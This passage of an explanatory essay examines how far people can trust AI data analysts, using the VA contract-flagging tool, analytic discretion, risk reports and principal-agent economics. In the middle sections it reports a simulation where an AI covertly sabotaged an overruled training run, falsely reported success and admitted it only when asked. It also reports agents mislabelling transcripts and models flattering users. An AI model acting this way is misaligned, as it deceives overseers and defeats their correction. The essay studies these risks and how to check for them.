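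The instructions can also limit which analyses the agents try. Miao and colleagues gave their agents a fixed list of choices to vary, and *ForkSCOPE* argues that such lists can understate the uncertainty. Switching from Claude to Codex would not reveal this problem if both used the same list. People who know the field could add options before the agents start, which would cost more than $100 but might add analyses that no agent would try.

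## How much trust the analyst needs

An AI analyst with access to one file can only write a report. It cannot spend money, sign contracts or change a school's timetable, but the person who asked for the report usually acts on it, so the analyst's choices affect what that person does. Similarly, Reinhart and Rogoff had no vote on the US budget, but a budget plan cited their averages. Confining the analyst to one file protects the school's computers, but a poor analytic choice can still lead the school to a poor decision about tutoring.

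### The 2025 review of veterans' contracts

In 2025, a tool that only produced a list was used in a review of contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, worked at the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. He started on 17 March and finished a first version of the tool the next day. ProPublica, a US news organisation, obtained the code and the contracts it flagged.

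The tool gave an OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, and told it to mark as "munchable" anything that did not directly support patient care. The model marked more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The model judged documents one at a time and ran no statistics, so it was not strictly an AI analyst, but officials received its conclusions much as they would an AI analyst's.

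The prompt did not define "core medical/benefits" services or give the model any basis for judging whether a price was reasonable, according to ProPublica, which published parts of it with comments from experts. The model flagged internet service for VA offices. It flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could do the work, although a hiring freeze was in force. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, after finding no details and assuming the contract was for administrative support.

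People had also revised the prompt in response to its results. Lavingia thought one passage probably dated from a session in which a colleague complained, "It's not being aggressive enough." ProPublica found that the only clarifications based on past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Suppose a first version wrongly flags 50 contracts and misses 50 it should have flagged. Correcting only the misses leaves all 50 wrong flags in place and probably adds more. The people writing the prompt are then selecting on results, and rerunning the final version would not reveal it.

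Lavingia said he passed the list to VA employees, with the flagged contracts at the top, and that nobody ended a contract without human review. The VA described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff. But employees told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited them to 255 characters, which is hardly enough to explain what a reviewer has misread.

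ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. This overlap does not show that the list caused the cancellations. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 of its roughly 76,000 contracts, and a random selection of that size would have included about 16 of the 2,000 flagged contracts. However, two dozen is a minimum, because the VA had not disclosed which contracts it cancelled. ProPublica later reported that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

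Old models, missing text and pressure for more cancellations are enough to explain the bad flags. A person could have exposed them with a simple check, by reading a random sample of 50 flagged contracts in full. Even if only one flag in ten was wrong, such a sample would have contained at least one wrong flag 99.5% of the time. Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

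### The range of discretion

The range of discretion is the span of results that an analyst could report and still pass review. Whether this range matters depends on the decision. Suppose a city will continue a tutoring programme if it raises scores by at least 1.0 point.

| Defensible results (points) | Width | What the analyst can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1.9 | 1.5 | Whether the programme continues |
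| 1.3 to 1.9 | 0.6 | Nothing, because it continues either way |
| 1.3 to 4.0 | 2.7 | Nothing, because it continues either way |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.2 | Whether the programme continues, but little depends on it |

The analyst has no influence over the decision with the widest range in the table and full control with the narrowest. But the narrowest range is less worrying than the other range that includes 1.0, because a wrong decision would cost less. Suppose the programme costs $1 million a year and each tenth of a point is worth $100,000, so that it breaks even at 1.0 point. If the true effect is 0.4, continuing the programme loses $600,000 a year. If it is 1.9, ending the programme forgoes $900,000 a year. If it is between 0.9 and 1.1, neither mistake costs more than $100,000 a year.

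A verdict rule can make the analyst influential again without changing the estimates. Suppose the defensible results run from 1.3 to 1.9, but the city continues the programme only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 1.0. With a standard error of 0.25, an estimate of 1.3 has an interval from 0.8 to 1.8 and fails the test, while an estimate of 1.9 has one from 1.4 to 2.4 and passes. The analyst's choice among defensible analyses can then determine whether the programme continues.

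The DACA study suggests how much a better-specified task can help. When researchers chose their own methods, half of them estimated that the programme had raised full-time work by 3.0 percentage points or less. If a government had required an increase of at least 3 points, its decision would have depended on which researcher it hired, with roughly even odds either way. With the cleaned file and fixed design, fewer than a quarter of the estimates were below 3 points.

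A reader with one report doesn't know the range. Running many analyses gives an estimate of it, but the ends are the hardest part to find. If the estimated range is 1.3 to 1.9, safely above the cut-off of 1.0, one overlooked sound analysis that gives 0.8 would extend it past the cut-off. Knowing that most results fall on one side isn't enough either. If 95% of the defensible analyses give more than 1.0, an analyst that ignores the results when choosing among them will rarely end the programme by accident, but one that selects on results can end it whenever it finds one of the other 5%. An m-value would show that such a report was unusual, but only if someone calculated it.

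For some methods, the range has no limits. Economists often fit a model of the economy by picking a few summary figures, called moments, and adjusting the model until it reproduces them. Suppose a clinic uses a very simple model of waiting times, in which the chance that a doctor calls a patient in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the patient has waited. In this model, the median wait is always 69% of the average wait. If the real waits have an average of 10 minutes and a median of 4, matching the average gives an average wait of 10 minutes, while matching the median gives an average of 5.8.

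*The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* (Andrews and Sanders, 2026) proves a much stronger result for models that are only approximately right. Under certain conditions, a researcher who knows the data can choose moments that produce any estimate, in many cases with little increase in the standard error. The paper's April version discusses restricting the choice of moments, giving reasons for it, or committing to it in advance. Without a safeguard like these, readers of such an estimate depend almost entirely on the analyst.

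### Mistakes, pleasing the user and aims of the AI's own

An analyst may end up at a convenient point in the range by mistake, because it is trying to please the user, or because it has an aim of its own. The evidence for these three explanations is very uneven.

Mistakes are the best documented. Most don't favour either result, so they would end a good programme about as often as they would save a bad one. They become one-sided when people look for them only after an unwelcome result, as seems to have happened with the VA prompt. Some mistakes also favour finishing the task. In an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude often ignored or misread signs that the systems it was working on were part of the real internet. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning".

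Good evidence also shows that models tend to tell users what they want to hear, although the size of the effect on data analysis varies a lot. The persona experiments found clear shifts towards a stated belief after a long search, and explicit instructions to find support often changed verdicts. The tendency persists in ordinary conversations with current models. In May, ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) reported Anthropic data in which Claude flattered users or validated bad ideas in a significant share of conversations about personal guidance. Anthropic has also studied conversations that could distort people's beliefs, for instance when an AI confirms a user's suspicion that their partner is manipulative. These conversations were not data analyses, but a head teacher who mentions her hopes for the tutoring invites the same response. Because she knows what she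 hoped to find, she can be more suspicious of a result that matches it.

Most of the evidence that AIs have aims of their own comes from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory that planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection during training. The agent's files recorded that it had objected to the plan and that the project lead had overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the training program load a file of zeros instead of the approved one. The program ran for three hours and finished without an error, but removed nothing. Gemini reported a routine success, and admitted the substitution only when the lead asked whether the run had used the approved file.

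Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change, an undisclosed backup, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs. A model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16%. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary work because Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, partly by trying versions on Gemini, and because Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

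The experiments on data analysis have not found an AI analyst pursuing an aim of its own, though few of them were designed to look for one. Such behaviour might be more likely when the data concern AI regulation or the model's own safety than when they are pupils' test scores. Lynch and colleagues also describe agents that mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. This is closer to data analysis, because such labels often become the data an analyst receives.

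### What developers' risk reports cover

AI companies have begun to publish their own assessments of such dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers what could happen if governments and other powerful organisations rely heavily on AI models, and one pathway it assesses is "decision sabotage within major governments". The models might manipulate decisions because they pursue dangerous goals, either persistently or only in some situations, or because they make mistakes of a more innocent kind when the stakes are high.

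Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible" and did not believe that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had dangerous coherent goals. The report also describes two extreme cases. Serious harm would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely. It would be highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, depending on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them. A reader who acts on an analysis without redoing it is closer to the second case, at least in terms of oversight.

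These reports are about catastrophes, so a low rating does not show whether a model will choose controls fairly in a study of tutoring. An earlier pilot report by Anthropic (2025) expressly left out sycophancy because, according to a talk about that work, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, it requires rather different tests and safeguards. That is sensible for a report on sabotage, but sycophancy is the tendency with the most evidence of deliberate-looking skew in data analysis.

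In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misalignment in high-stakes settings will cause catastrophic harm from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had raised a similar doubt in March about the tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

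In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

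The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

A model's limited capabilities are less reassuring for data analysis than for most of the dangers in these reports. A model needs considerable skill to copy itself out of a company's computers unnoticed, but almost none to choose a measure that could skew an estimate. For example, it could measure immigration by yearly migration instead of the share of foreign-born residents, and a reviewer would accept either. One skewed estimate is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so a model can be rated low for catastrophic risk even though its ordinary analyses need checking.

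### Comparing the risk with the price of reruns

A rough calculation can show whether more checking is worth paying for:

expected loss = q × u × L

Here q is the chance that the analyst picks an analysis for its result and so changes the decision, u is the chance that nobody notices, and L is the loss from the wrong decision. If every defensible result falls on the same side of the cut-off, q is zero and this risk requires no trust in the analyst.

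Suppose q is 10% for the city's programme. A reasonable starting point for u is 70%, because the auditor tested by Luo and colleagues, when it had only the paper, missed 68% of the projects that reported the best of several results. L is $600,000 if the city continues a programme whose true effect is 0.4. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.7 × $600,000, or $42,000.

Miao and colleagues' 60 runs on the immigration data cost about $100. If a statistician charges $2,000 to compare the results, the whole check costs about $2,100. It pays for itself if it catches at least 5% of the cases that would otherwise go unnoticed. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller q and for a school whose programme is a hundredth of the size.

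| Decision | q | u | L | Expected loss | Share of unnoticed cases the $2,100 check must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 10% | 70% | $600,000 | $42,000 | 5% |
| City | 1% | 70% | $600,000 | $4,200 | 50% |
| School | 10% | 70% | $6,000 | $420 | Not worth the price |
| School | 1% | 70% | $6,000 | $42 | Not worth the price |

The school could still pay $100 for the runs alone and look at the spread itself. In the third row, this is worthwhile if it catches about a quarter of the cases.

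The value of q is the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody has measured it for ordinary requests. Replays like those of Gunsilius and colleagues can help narrow it down, because they show how strongly an agent's choice depends on the result. But they do not give the probability of a wrong decision, and they apply only to the task replayed.

The reruns also have to be varied enough to produce different analytic choices. If the city sends one model the same request sixty times, every run may make the same choice, which would leave u at 70% and waste the city's money. Ordinary mistakes need a separate allowance, because q covers only choices that depend on the result.

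Small losses can add up when many people use the same model. In the last row, no school should spend $100 to avoid an expected loss of $42. But if 1,000 schools are in this position, their combined expected loss is $42,000, and a shared test of the model could be worth far more than any one school would pay. The test would have to use data and questions very similar to the schools' own, since Sonnet 5.5's restraint with the restaurant data did not carry over to the simulated trials.

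### The economics of delegated analysis

Economists have studied this situation as a principal–agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose preferences may differ. *Optimal Estimation When Researcher and Social Preferences Are Misaligned* (Spiess, 2025) applies the idea to experiments in which the researcher chooses how to adjust the estimate for controls, such as pupils' autumn scores. Good adjustments make the estimate more precise, but the freedom to choose them also lets the researcher search for a preferred result. The person who commissions the work has to set rules that preserve the gain in precision while preventing that search.

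One such rule is to require an unbiased estimator, meaning a procedure whose estimates are right on average over repeated experiments. Let τ be the true effect, τ̂ the estimate and t the value that the analyst would like to report. If the analyst wants to be close to t, it tries to minimise

E[(τ̂ − t)²] = Var(τ̂) + (E[τ̂] − t)².

For an unbiased estimator, E[τ̂] equals τ, so the last term is (τ − t)², which the analyst cannot change. The analyst can only reduce the variance, which the client also wants.

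Suppose the true effect is 1 and the analyst would like to report 2. It tries to minimise a score equal to the procedure's variance plus the squared distance between its average estimate and 2. With no restriction, it might pick a procedure that gives 1.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Among unbiased procedures, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 1.25 and one with 0.3 scores 1.09, so the analyst prefers the more precise one even though it would still like to report 2.

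The rule has to cover the whole procedure, including the search. If an analyst calculates two independent unbiased estimates, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and reports the larger, its reports will be too high by 0.28 on average. A reader who sees only the formula for the reported estimate would think the estimate was unbiased.

Spiess's solution is to split the sample. Suppose the city has drawn lots for places among 1,600 pupils. It gives the analyst the full records of 800, which the analyst can use however it likes to build a formula that predicts summer scores from what the school knew before the lottery. The city applies the formula to the other 800, subtracts each pupil's predicted score from the actual one, and compares the results for pupils who got a place with those for pupils who did not. Because chance decided who got a place, the formula cannot favour either group on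 average, and a bad formula only makes the estimate noisier. The city can then swap the halves, repeat the procedure, and average the two estimates, so that every pupil contributes to the result.

This would suit an AI analyst well, since the AI could search freely. But the method depends on the lottery and controls only the adjustment. It would not stop an analyst from picking a flattering outcome, and it cannot make two groups comparable when a head teacher has given the places to the weakest pupils.

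Maximilian Kasy and Jann Spiess extended the approach to analysis plans in 2024, in work that *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) cites on the value of committing in advance. Their decision-maker cannot tell whether an analyst left out a result because it was unavailable or because it was inconvenient. The city encourages selective reporting if it believes whatever it sees, but it penalises an analyst whose data really were incomplete if it treats every gap as bad news.

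A plan eases this conflict. Before seeing the data, the analyst uses its expertise to propose a valid test and the results it will use. The city then makes the worst assumption about any planned result missing from the report. If the plan is to average the effects on maths and reading, and the report omits reading, the city fills in the lowest possible reading score. An analyst that wants the programme to continue can therefore never gain by leaving out a result.

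The city has to know the analyst's aim before it can make the worst-case assumption about a missing result. A drug company seeking approval has an obvious aim. An AI analyst that is trying to please probably favours the result the user hopes for. If the analyst's aim is unknown, nobody can say which assumption is the worst, and the safest response may be to leave the question undecided.

The client should also settle how the estimate will lead to a decision. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) proposes a "normative pre-analysis plan", written before anyone collects data, that sets out the policies under consideration, the measure of welfare, the estimator and the decision rule. The city's plan would include the cut-off of 1.0 and whether it applies to the estimate or to the confidence interval.

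No pre-analysis plan covers everything. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) models a researcher who registers the best specification given what is known beforehand, learns something from the data, finds another specification better and reports both. Planning for every such discovery would be impractical. The paper mentions follow-up work to one study that took ten more plans, totalling 368 pages, and although an AI could write that much in minutes, somebody would still have to read it.

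A plan drafted by the analyst may also leave out an awkward question. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) models a researcher who decides what to study on behalf of someone with different priorities. The researcher may choose not to study something if they expect that person to overreact to the finding. Similarly, an analyst that thinks the city cares too much about attendance might not propose it as an outcome. Rerunning the plan would not reveal the omission, so the city should write the list of outcomes itself.

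### Cheap reruns and hidden selection

Analysing a supplied file arguably needs less trust than most work people give to AI, because the file doesn't change and the analyst doesn't carry out its own recommendations. The reader can restart the analyst from the same point, give the file to another company's model, or ask for the best analysis that contradicts the first report. The reader can easily repeat these checks many times. If the results all fall on one side of the cut-off, the reader doesn't need to know why any of the analysts made the choices it did.

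The opposing argument is that every one of those reports can be sound and still come from a skewed choice. Reruns show only where models' choices differ, so they cannot reveal a preference that all the models share. The replay correction needs hundreds of runs with the original model, which its developer may have withdrawn by the time anyone questions the report. Low prices also make it easier for a user to keep asking until she gets the answer she wanted.

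Which case is stronger depends on the source of the skew. Models from different companies are less likely to make the same mistake, and asking the question in neutral, hopeful and sceptical forms should reveal a tendency to please. Varied reruns therefore work reasonably well against the two sources of skew with the most evidence behind them. They would help much less against an aim or a blind spot that models share. For that, the reader needs a person who knows the field, or evidence from outside the file.

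All of this assumes that the decision can wait and that a mistake is not too hard to reverse. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight told ProPublica about the veterans' contracts: "There's a lot of dominoes that go with canceling just one contract." Reading 50 flagged contracts in full would have been very little work for the VA, but the executive order had allowed 30 days for about 76,000 contracts.
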